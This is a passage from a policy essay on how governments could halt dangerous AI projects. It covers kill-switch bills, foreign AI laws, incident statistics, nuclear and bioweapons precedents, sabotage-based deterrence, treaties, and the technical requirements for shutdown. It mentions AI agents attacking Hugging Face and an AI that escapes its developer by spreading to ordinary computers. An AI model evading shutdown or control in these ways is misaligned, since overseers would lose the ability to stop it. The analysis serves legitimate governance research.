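Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours light regulation, told Reason that the government was "very unlikely" to be able to use a law like the AI Kill Switch Act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). He thinks officials are more likely to misuse it, and that companies would treat the legal minimum as sufficient. The Hugging Face attack supports his point about speed, since it was over before the government could have issued an order. It is weaker evidence about a system that takes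 weeks to do its damage.

Lieu does not want to stop AI development. He and Brett Guthrie, a Republican, said in October that slowing it down was not an option, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Lieu presented his bill as a safety measure that would not prevent anyone from building a model. On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

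The FRONTIER Act comes closer to providing the legal authority that the first claim requires. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would cover work before release. The word "imminent" could still prevent its use, because experts might agree that a project was extremely dangerous but disagree about whether the danger was weeks or years away. In September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the bill was with the Energy and Commerce Committee and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November. In late November, the bill's supporters were still arguing about whether it should override stricter state laws.

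On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy tried to pass a separate bill requiring a kill switch that the companies would control. He needed every senator's consent, but Rand Paul objected that the requirement might extend to search engines and medical software, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing superintelligence. Their proposal is the only one of the four that would prohibit the work before an incident or imminent danger arises.

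### The law in other countries

Perez examined forty AI laws, standards and policies from around the world and found that only seven contain binding requirements to stop something. The proportion is low partly because the forty include nine technical standards and corporate commitments, which mostly lack legal force, and thirteen American state laws on companion chatbots. Most of the seven let an authority suspend a service or require a company to do so, and Perez describes none that lets an authority halt a model's training.

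The European Union has the clearest power over a frontier model. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power applies to the European market, so an American developer could comply by leaving Europe and keep training at home. The Act also requires "high-risk" systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it gives the right to press it to people working for the company using the system, not to any public authority.

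China's rules mainly control information. Under measures that took effect in 2023, a company that offers generative AI must promptly stop producing illegal content when it finds any, and regulators can suspend the service if the company refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious. Rules on humanlike AI services, which followed in July 2026, require a company to limit or stop such a service if it discovers a major security threat, and let regulators order a stop if the company will not make corrections. Beijing could probably do more than these rules provide for. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the finance company Ant Group's share sale, which would have been the world's largest, two days before trading was due to begin.

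South Korea and Vietnam have given officials more explicit powers over systems that are already running. The head of any central government agency in Korea can require an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives, although the company can refuse for good cause. Perez doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. Vietnamese authorities can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The United States, where most of the leading developers are, has no equivalent power.

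### Whether states are obliged to act

Some lawyers argue that governments already have a legal duty to regulate AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) rely on the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no excuse for delaying action against serious and irreversible harm. They regard it as a general principle of international law and argue that, combined with the human right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk that AI could cause human extinction, even though experts disagree about how large that risk is.

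Courts have occasionally enforced such a duty. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level, relying partly on the right to life. But scientists agreed about climate change far more than they agree about AI. Druzin and his colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute exactly what the precautionary principle means, and the United States has long denied that it is binding law.

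A duty to reduce a risk is also much weaker than a duty to close a project, because a government could claim to have reduced the risk by requiring audits. Where the duty applies, it covers the state's own dangerous projects as well as private ones, so it could also support the second claim. It would not give a president any new domestic power, since American law would still determine what the government could order a company to do.

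### When nobody stops a harmful system

Perez's analysis of AI incidents suggests how often a lack of authority matters in practice. The 1,400 cases came from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified them separately. Perez removed 187 cases because AI was incidental to the harm.

Of the 1,213 that remained, nobody stopped the system in 972. A company that withdrew its product after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In the other 241 cases, the stop came about as follows:

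| What stopped the system | Cases |
|---|---|
| The company or another private institution | 76 |
| A government agency or executive order | 58 |
| A court | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 |
| An automatic cut-off in the system | 32 |

Agencies and courts together stopped 99 systems, or about 8% of the total. They can act decisively when the law gives them clear authority, as the Federal Aviation Administration did in 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after flight-control software contributed to two fatal crashes.

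In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, someone had the means and the authority to stop the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop would have been possible if either the law or the technology had been different. Perez calls a case a legal gap if the technology existed but nobody had the authority to use it or to make the company use it. Courts in several American states, for example, kept using a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend, years after researchers had documented its errors. He calls a case a technical gap if somebody would first have had to invent a way to stop the system in time. No law could have made a Tesla on Autopilot brake in 2016, for example, when it drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky.

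The gap was legal in 506 of the 632 cases. But among the 35 that involved AI agents, it was legal in only five and technical in 30.

These numbers are uncertain. The two models' answers matched in 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez checked 24 difficult cases where the answers matched and changed five. He also decided in advance to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem, and he accepts that a reader could reasonably call many of those cases technical. The database contains only reported incidents, so it probably omits many that people stopped quietly. Half of the 30 technical gaps among agents involved vehicles, and only six involved software agents, which are the most similar to the systems that attacked Hugging Face.

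Regulators can sometimes order a company to delete a model even when no AI law applies. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission found that a photo company, Everalbum, had trained facial recognition on customers' pictures without proper consent, and ordered it to delete the resulting models. Regulators could use the same remedy against a frontier developer that had broken privacy law, without proving that its model was dangerous. But the commission relied on Everalbum's sworn statement that it had obeyed, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company has kept a copy.

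An order to stop an AI agent has to cover more than one company. Perez identifies six places where somebody could intervene: the model, the agent's connections to other services, the computers running the agent's program, the computers running the model, the chips in those computers, and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If the developer shuts off the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect. If a cloud provider shuts down the agent's program, somebody may be able to restart it elsewhere. None of the forty laws and policies Perez examined covers the computers running the agent's program, the chips or the power supply. A government could therefore have the legal power to make the developer turn off its model but no authority over the other companies whose computers the agent was using.

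## Force and how much it achieves

A government that has decided to close an AI developer on its own soil should find it physically easy. A data centre is a large building in a known place, and its owners have no army to defend it. Police can enter it, or the electricity company can stop a training run by cutting the power. Japan needed 2,500 officers to raid the compounds of Aum Shinrikyo, which had made nerve gas and might have used it on them. An AI company's engineers probably wouldn't resist. A court could later order the government to return the building, but the work would already have stopped, at least for a while.

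A project abroad is much harder to close. If the host government shares the alarm, its own police can close it. If the host government shelters the project, the alarmed state has to use sanctions, sabotage or an attack. A developer with computers in several countries would pose both problems at once.

Attacks on private projects abroad are rare, and the missile strike on the Al-Shifa factory in Sudan probably hit the wrong target. States have a longer record of attacking each other's nuclear programmes. That record shows what force can achieve and how long the effect lasts, but it is weak evidence of whether a government would move against a company.

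### Osirak and the Syrian reactor

Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, written before the strikes of 2025, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 when someone targeted nuclear sites or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. The first target was a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, which the Allies thought was the weak point of Germany's bomb project. A commando raid failed in 1942. In November 1943 aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant and set production back by a few months. When Germany tried to ship the heavy water out in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry. The Allies needed several attempts to deal with one plant, even though they were fighting a world war and had no diplomatic consequences to worry about.

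On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq for peaceful purposes. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built three, four or five bombs and that another Holocaust would have followed. Begin believed his country's existence was at stake and used force, much as states would respond to a threat to everyone if the first claim is right.

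Scholars still dispute whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and concluded that the raid set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. According to USC Dornsife, her article described the earlier effort as "both directionless and disorganized". After the raid, Saddam committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and by 1987 Iraq had started work on the weapon itself, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Iraq was nearly able to build a bomb when the Gulf War interrupted the programme in 1991. The political scientist Dan Reiter had already argued that the raid did not substantially delay Iraq and may have hastened its work, and Arms Control Wonk (2005) checked his footnotes and agreed.

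Braut-Hegghammer accepts that the raid forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. If Saddam would have decided to build a bomb anyway, the raid may have gained Israel years, but nobody can know whether he would have. Some of the evidence also comes from Iraqi scientists looking back after two lost wars, who may have preferred to remember their early work as harmless. Still, the raid destroyed its target completely, and ten years later Iraq was closer to a bomb than it had been before the raid.

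The new programme was also better hidden. American bombers missed some Iraqi sites in 1991 because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, warns that a strike can drive a programme underground while giving outsiders a false sense of security.

Israel had a clearer success in Syria. In September 2007 it bombed a reactor at al-Kibar that North Korea had helped to build and that had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, and few foreign leaders complained. There is no public sign that Syria replaced the reactor, though the civil war that began there in 2011 may be part of the reason.

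President George W. Bush had refused to carry out that attack himself. He wrote in his memoir that the air force could have destroyed the reactor "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or announced justification would have caused severe blowback. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli study of the two raids, lists other reasons to hesitate, including the risk of sanctions or escalation into war, and the chance that a hostile regime would change or give up its programme if left alone.

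Braut-Hegghammer's brief suggests that strikes work best early. A country that has barely started may find the cost of starting again too high and may struggle to find another supplier, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster and has officials with an interest in doing so. Syria fits this pattern better than Iraq, which had no organised weapons programme when it was struck in 1981 and tried harder to build weapons afterwards. A frontier AI developer resembles the advanced country because its staff have already built several models and know how to build another.

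### Stuxnet and the strikes on Iran

In the late 2000s, malicious software called Stuxnet destroyed a significant share of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. The United States and Israel reportedly made it. No open war followed, and avoiding war is the main attraction of sabotage. But any delay was temporary. Iran replaced its losses, and by June 2025 it had three known enrichment plants in operation and about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade.

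That month, during a 12-day war, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites at Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan. President Trump said they had "obliterated" the programme. A leaked assessment by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months" (Arms Control Association, *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*). A week later the Pentagon's spokesman said the programme had been set back one to two years (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*). Israel's Atomic Energy Commission said the setback was "many years", and the director of the CIA reportedly agreed (CSIS, *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

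Some of this disagreement may come from people answering different questions. A country can lose most of its enrichment industry and still keep enough material and machines to build one bomb quickly. Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). By those estimates, the attack added about six months to the fastest route. Ephraim Asculai, who worked at Israel's Atomic Energy Commission for more than forty years, told Israel National News in November 2026 (*The threat from Isfahan*) that he was not certain the damage would delay the whole programme by more than another two or three years.

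The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026, partly to stop it from getting a bomb. After two months the American estimate had not changed. The Americans had aimed mainly at conventional forces and Iran's leadership. Few nuclear targets remained that bombs could easily and safely destroy, and Iran still had its uranium, probably deep underground. David Albright, a former UN inspector, thought Israel's killing of nuclear scientists had done harder-to-measure damage. He said that knowledge survives a bombing, but "know-how certainly can be destroyed".

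The strikes also made Iran's nuclear work much harder to monitor. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited its facilities almost daily before June 2025. In November 2026 they still could not say where the enriched uranium was or what condition it was in, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency believes the stockpile would be enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The US State Department is offering $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that its own intelligence is incomplete. A government that uses force to stop a project may therefore lose its best way to check whether the project has stopped.

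Iran does not seem to have rushed to rebuild. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the strikes had "really rolled back the program significantly", according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*. In autumn 2026 he said there was no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the bombed sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. So the attacks have probably worked better than the most pessimistic estimates of 2025 implied, although Iran's leaders may have decided to wait.

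If Iran does rebuild, it may do so under Pickaxe Mountain, near Natanz. American and Israeli officials believe Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels there. Outside analysts estimate that the halls are at least 100 metres down, while the heaviest American bunker-busting bomb reportedly penetrates about 60 metres. Repeated strikes might still collapse the entrances or cut off the power. But CSIS, a Washington think tank cited by Croucher, judges that bombing Iran every few months is unsustainable.

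### Countries that others leave alone

States with nuclear weapons have rarely faced such attacks. In the early 1960s President Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme, with options that included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. The United States held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. In 1969, when China had the bomb, the Soviet Union considered striking Chinese nuclear sites but did not. Fuhrmann records one attempt on a nuclear-armed state. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, but they landed nowhere near it.

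Fear of war also protected some countries that did not yet have a bomb. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant and called it off at the last minute. In 1994 William Perry, the American defence secretary, was prepared to risk a war to stop North Korea's programme, but the United States made a deal with North Korea, which tested a bomb 12 years later.

The countries without nuclear weapons that were attacked were enemies of the attacker, and none was a democracy. Iraq and Syria also had only one critical facility each when Israel struck, so a single successful raid could achieve most of what Israel wanted. Fuhrmann names six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy.

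The leading AI companies are in the United States, and their closest foreign rivals are in China. Both countries have nuclear weapons and many data centres, so the history of attacks on nuclear programmes contains no successful precedent for bombing AI projects in either country. A state that had no nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed ally would be in much more danger of attack if it sheltered a dangerous project.

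### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang hope that the threat of force would make its use unnecessary. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, states would hold back from building superintelligence because they expected rivals to wreck the attempt. Rivals would have good reason to do so, since a state that lost control of its system would endanger them along with everyone else, and a state that kept control could dominate them.

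*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the possible attacks as a ladder:

1. Spies read a developer's internal messages and break into its employees' devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly degrade the training, make chips fail more often or steal the model weights.
3. Hackers openly attack the data centre or its power plant, or delete the developer's code.
4. Armed forces attack the data centre or the power plant physically.
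5. The attacker hits many data centres at once or threatens assets that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states would seldom need the fourth step. The results of a training run are hard to predict even when nobody interferes, so a developer might not realise that sabotage had made its new model disappointing. No country can reliably protect a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

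The proposal depends on several assumptions. Each state must be able to see what its rivals are building and tell a bid for superintelligence apart from an ordinary commercial service. Leaders must be rational, and each side must know that the other is ready to attack, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. AI chips must stay out of the hands of groups that deterrence would not restrain. Data centres must remain easy to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would like states to agree to build them far from cities and not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences.

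In an essay on the proposal, MIRI objects that no clear red line exists and that a developer can resume from a saved copy. Stuxnet and the later strikes on Iran fit the second objection, since they delayed the nuclear programme without ending it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang have a partial answer, because they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. They want it to hold long enough for states to agree on inspections, and a delay of a year or two might be enough.

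Sabotage can slow a project without the victim noticing, but it can deter only a victim that knows about it, and a nuclear-armed victim that knows who attacked it may retaliate. The two sides would have to find a level of damage that frightens the builder without starting a war, and they might disagree about where that is. Because successful sabotage is secret, the public record cannot settle whether anyone has already tried it on an AI company.

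### A treaty backed by force

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue for an international ban on building superintelligence in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and on its website. In *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website, they argue that any government that understood the danger would want to join, out of fear for its own survival. North Korea broke international law to get nuclear weapons and has never used them, because its leaders do not want to die either.

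Some leaders might not understand the danger, or might think that superintelligence had a 95% chance of making them rich and a 5% chance of killing everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares would have such leaders face a coalition of major powers that treated any attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their own lives. The members would monitor each other, warn in advance that they would use force, and attack the project if a country went ahead anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that the country might respond with war, and consider even war justified to save the human race.

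Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect less of treaties, but they agree that a government's promise to stop is worthless if nobody would punish the government for breaking it. They write that without the threat of force "treaties will be reneged".

Enforcing the treaty could itself cause a catastrophe. Suppose an attack on a nuclear-armed country has a one in five chance of starting a war that kills two billion people. The expected toll is 400 million, or 5% of the world's eight billion people. If we count only deaths among people now alive, the attack is worth making if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than five percentage points. These numbers are invented, but the decision depends heavily on how likely a government thinks extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, so for them the attack is easily justified. An official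 who puts the risk at 5% would refuse, especially if the attack would only delay the project.

The website cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for this kind of enforcement, but what followed makes it a less reassuring one. The United States was at war with Iran again within nine months, and the uranium is still missing. Although Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, it choked off shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried a fifth of the world's oil supplies.

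A treaty would still help without military strikes. Inspectors from several countries could warn of a project early, when pressure might be enough to stop it. A government that wanted to stop its own project could also do so with less fear that its rivals would continue. The hardest case would be a violation by the United States or China, whose membership matters most and which other countries would be most afraid to attack.

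### What a halt requires

A government that wants to end an AI project, alone or under a treaty, has to deal with the project's chips, model weights and people. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, list the measures that could be needed and grade how ready each one is. They also work at MIRI, and they call their grades preliminary.

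AI chips are the first thing to control, because nobody can train a frontier model without thousands of them. Governments can already track shipments from the manufacturers, inspect data centres and post monitors inside them. The technology for chips to securely report their own location is much less ready. Governments could also stop factories from making new AI chips. Only a few dozen advanced plants produce them, and a rival government can check from outside whether a plant is running. Barnett and colleagues think such a moratorium could delay dangerous AI by decades if it came soon enough, but it would leave existing chips in use.

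The weights are harder to deal with. Closing a data centre stops every program running in it, but a copy of the weights may survive on a backup drive somewhere else. Like the enriched uranium in a bomb programme, weights are the product of a long and expensive process and can outlast the plant that made them, but unlike uranium they are easy to copy. Officials would therefore have to secure every copy before anyone moved one, which means acting without warning. Aum expected a raid, and this gave it time to destroy its sarin.

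Large data centres are much harder to hide than centrifuges in a tunnel. A government that controls all of them can prevent a hidden copy from running at scale.

The staff could also restart the project by resigning, moving abroad and building a similar model from memory, if somebody gave them enough chips. Barnett and colleagues suggest tracking key researchers and banning some lines of research into better algorithms. Those measures would intrude on people's lives far more than counting chips does, but they may become necessary if algorithms improve enough to make small collections of hardware dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares argue for haste because of the same possibility in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, another page on their book's website. A ban today would affect a few enormous facilities, they say, but in ten years a laptop might be enough for serious AI work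 if chips and algorithms keep improving.

An AI system that has escaped its developer would be even harder to stop. If it runs only in data centres, the authorities can find them and turn them off. If it has spread to ordinary people's computers, Barnett and colleagues are unsure whether anyone could shut it down. They suggest studying options such as cutting off parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics across a wide area with electromagnetic pulses. A government would need to be very sure of the danger before using such measures on its own cities.

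### Copies and followers

If a developer has already published its model's weights, closing it can prevent its later models but not the spread of the published one. Anyone with suitable computers can download that model, change it and pass it on. A government can ban further downloads and pursue people who ignore the ban, but it cannot recall the copies already on private machines in many countries.

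Companies that publish their models' weights are some way behind the leaders. If a government closes only the leaders, the delay will last at most about as long as these companies need to catch up, and then anyone can have what the closed companies had. The delay could be shorter, because staff from the closed companies would be looking for jobs and might join the companies that remain.

Private rivals limit the effect of stopping one project in the same way. Dario Amodei estimates that closing one leading American company would gain only a few months, and that closing them all might gain six to twelve months, or more if China also slowed down or lost its access to chips. A delay of six to twelve months is similar to the more cautious estimates for the Iranian strikes, and a government could achieve it at home without military force.

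### A timing example

Governments usually learn what a model can do when the public does, some time after the model is finished. Suppose an American company finishes training a dangerous model on day 0, uses it internally for four months and releases it on day 120. A second American company finishes an equally dangerous model on day 90. The government needs three days to issue an order once it learns of the danger, about as long as the Commerce Department took in June 2026. The table compares this case with a faster government and with governments that learn of the danger sooner.

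| When the government learns of the danger | Day the order takes effect | The second company's model on that day |
|---|---|---|
| At release, and acts within three days | 123 | 33 days old |
| At release, and acts within one day | 121 | 31 days old |
| 30 days before release | 93 | 3 days old |
| On day 10, from an inspector inside the company | 13 | 77 days from completion |

A government that worked three times as fast would shorten the model's life by two days out of 123, or less than 2%. Government access to the model 30 days before release would shorten it by about a quarter. Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites companies to offer similar access. An inspector inside the company would shorten it by almost 90%. If the company published the model's weights on day 120, only early access or an inspector would give the government enough warning to prevent copying.

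In this example, the inspector's warning is also the only one that comes in time to stop the second model. In the other three cases the government has to find and close two finished projects, and it may not know about the second. Amodei's proposed 14-day wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor would be just long enough for the government to act on an inspector's warning, since an order on day 13 would arrive before the wait ended.

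The four months are an assumption, and if a company released its models after two weeks, the government would have much less to miss. The danger might also be greatest in the first days, when nobody yet knows what the model will do, or months later, when the company gives it more freedom. If everything goes wrong on the first day, even the inspector is too late, and only preventing the training would help.

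In theory, a government would have more time to stop a project abroad. If a Chinese developer reached the same point six to twelve months after the first American one, it would finish between day 180 and day 365. An American government that closed its domestic companies on day 123 would then have between two and eight months to persuade the foreign developer to stop, or to sabotage or attack its project. By comparison, the Americans who planned the bombing of Fordow could draw on more than 15 years of study of the site.

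## When governments closed their own dangerous programmes and when they did not

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons in 1989. But governments have also continued programmes despite serious warnings, sometimes from their own scientists.

### Nixon and biological weapons

By the late 1960s the US Army had stockpiled seven germs and toxins, including anthrax and botulinum. It kept them in refrigerated bunkers at Pine Bluff Arsenal, loaded into bomblets and spray tanks. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that President Nixon ended the programme just as 25 years of work had reached fruition.

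Nixon had ordered a review soon after taking office, the first in more than 15 years. The State and Defense departments, the intelligence agencies and a panel of scientists worked on it for over six months. On 25 November 1969 he announced that the United States would renounce biological warfare, confine its research to defence and dispose of its stocks. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), in the Public Papers of the Presidents, he justified the decision by saying that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics.

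Officials also had more practical reasons. The review had found no compelling military advantage in the weapons. A commander could not know how many people would fall ill, or how soon, and the disease might spread to his own troops. Nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled the president saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised the government, argued that germ weapons were cheap enough for poor countries, so the United States had nothing to gain by showing others how to make them.

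The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the ability to wage biological war, but the defence secretary, Melvin Laird, favoured giving it up. Nixon kept the country's chemical weapons and promised only that it would not use them first. His formal order, the U.S. State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to treat the two separately.

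The army destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972, but in 1975 a Senate committee revealed that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite the president's order. The amount was tiny by military standards but enough to kill thousands of people, and nobody in the White House had known about it.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. By 1989 it had six bombs and part of a seventh. Each had an estimated yield of 10 to 18 kilotons, about the same as the Hiroshima bomb, according to *Arsenal and Missile Types* by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats.

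South Africa's government never planned to use its nuclear weapons in combat. Stumpf (1995), the nuclear official who later chaired the committee that dismantled them, describes a three-stage strategy that the government adopted in April 1978. At first it would neither confirm nor deny having the weapons. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would privately tell the United States or another power about them, hoping for help. If no help came, it might announce the weapons or test one underground. The strategy never went beyond the first stage.

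Some South African officials doubted the weapons' value before the government changed. Van Wyk and Möser (2019), in *1989 in South(ern) Africa*, found an unsigned foreign ministry memorandum from September 1988 that opposed the whole idea. The officials who wrote it asked against whom the country could use such a bomb in the open spaces of Africa, and warned that fallout would devastate the region. They argued that the bomb had not deterred guerrilla attacks or sanctions, and that the superpowers might attack first if South Africa confirmed it had one. South Africa, they wrote, was now "fully capable of destroying itself". They were worried about their own country and its neighbours, and danger was one of several arguments they gave.

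South Africa's arms company and nuclear agency still wanted to keep the country's nuclear weapons at that point. In December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba signed an agreement that ended the border war and led 50,000 Cuban soldiers to leave Angola. Soviet influence in the region was also shrinking. Stumpf writes that the deterrent had become "superfluous" and could become a liability. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, set up a committee of experts within weeks and gave the written order to dismantle the weapons on 26 February 1990. By then the arms company preferred to work on satellites and conventional missiles, and de Klerk recalled that nobody argued strongly against him.

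When de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993, he gave the end of the Cold War and the Cuban withdrawal as his reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa Says It Once Built Atomic Bombs*. The FW de Klerk Foundation's *On the 30th anniversary of decision to dismantle nuclear programme* adds that he had always seriously doubted whether the weapons made sense. Babbage argues instead, in *White Elephants*, that the white government wanted to prevent the African National Congress (ANC), the liberation movement likely to govern next, from using the bombs or passing them on.

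The evidence is mixed on whether South Africa gave up its bombs to keep them from the ANC. The head of the intelligence service later said he had worried about the ANC getting the weapons, partly because Nelson Mandela was close to Libya's Muammar Gaddafi. In November 1989 the nuclear agency also wanted South Africa to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty soon because the ANC might come to power. But de Klerk never mentioned such a fear, and Stumpf, who worked on the dismantling, did not think he had it. De Klerk would have had good reason to keep quiet about it while negotiating with Mandela. In either case, the bombs had stopped being useful to the people who controlled them, because their enemy had left or because they expected to lose the bombs to a successor they distrusted.

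### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union had even less excuse than South Africa for keeping its weapons. It had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it did not need biological weapons to deter anyone, and it had promised to give them up. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, records that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme at the end of 1971, a few months before they signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The whole programme became illegal when the convention took effect in March 1975.

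The Soviet biological weapons programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites and became the largest and most sophisticated of its kind in any country, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 agents along with the means to deliver them. Factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tonnes within a year if a major war seemed near. The bombers and spray systems could reach Europe and China but not the American mainland outside Alaska, so the programme added little to Soviet forces against the United States, the country's main enemy.

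Soviet leaders' reasons for thinking this worth the risk are hard to explain. Leitenberg, who interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, a directorate of the General Staff and officials who ran the defence industry. These people knew the most about the dangers, but their careers depended on the work. American agencies may also have accidentally given Soviet leaders a reason to continue. The FBI and the US Army were feeding false information to Soviet intelligence through a double agent, and after November 1969 they used him to claim that the United States had secretly kept its own offensive programme. Officials in Washington found out and stopped the scheme in mid-1971. Leitenberg concluded that the lie had made no difference to the Soviet decision.

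In April 1979 the Soviet programme killed at least 68 people when maintenance workers at a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk failed to replace a filter and anthrax spores drifted over a neighbourhood. The authorities blamed bad meat. Boris Yeltsin, then the local Communist Party chief, later said that the head of the KGB had telephoned the defence minister and ordered him to scrap the production facilities. Yeltsin believed that this had happened, then learned that the laboratories had moved to another region (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*).

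Yeltsin had a motive for saying that others had deceived him, but the history of a plant in Kazakhstan supports part of his story. NTI's *Joint Stock Company “Biomedpreparat-Engineering Center”* describes how a site at Stepnogorsk, founded in 1982, took over the anthrax research that the military had cut back at Sverdlovsk. Specialists and equipment followed between 1984 and 1987. By 1988 the new site had developed the deadliest anthrax in the Soviet arsenal, about three times as lethal as Sverdlovsk's. Western experts estimated that the site could make 300 tonnes in ten months, though it never went into full production. Officials had responded to the accident by moving the work further from a large city rather than ending it.

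Other states did not correct the mistake. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that Western intelligence had completely missed the production of germ weapons before the leak. The United States then declined to make a formal complaint under the convention. The CIA asked Meselson, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up biological weapons, to examine the evidence. He doubted the agency's explanation that the largest remaining programme had caused the outbreak, and in 1989 he told the Senate that the facts supported the story about meat. He changed his mind only after visiting Sverdlovsk in 1992 and 1993 and plotting where the victims had been.

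Mikhail Gorbachev also failed to close the programme. In November 1986 his Politburo discussed destroying the stocks while keeping the rest of the programme. A senior scientist defected to Britain in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Gorbachev denied that the programme existed, although Politburo documents prove that he knew about it. His country was collapsing, and his military officials habitually lied to him. Yeltsin banned the programme in 1992 but left the same officials in charge. In 2014 Leitenberg still did not know whether Russia had ended it, because three military laboratories remained closed to foreigners.

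### The hydrogen bomb

The scientists who opposed the hydrogen bomb had much better access to their government than any critic of the Soviet programme had. In late October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the country should rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which would get most of its power from nuclear fusion. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, chaired the committee. All eight members present advised against a rush to build the new bomb.

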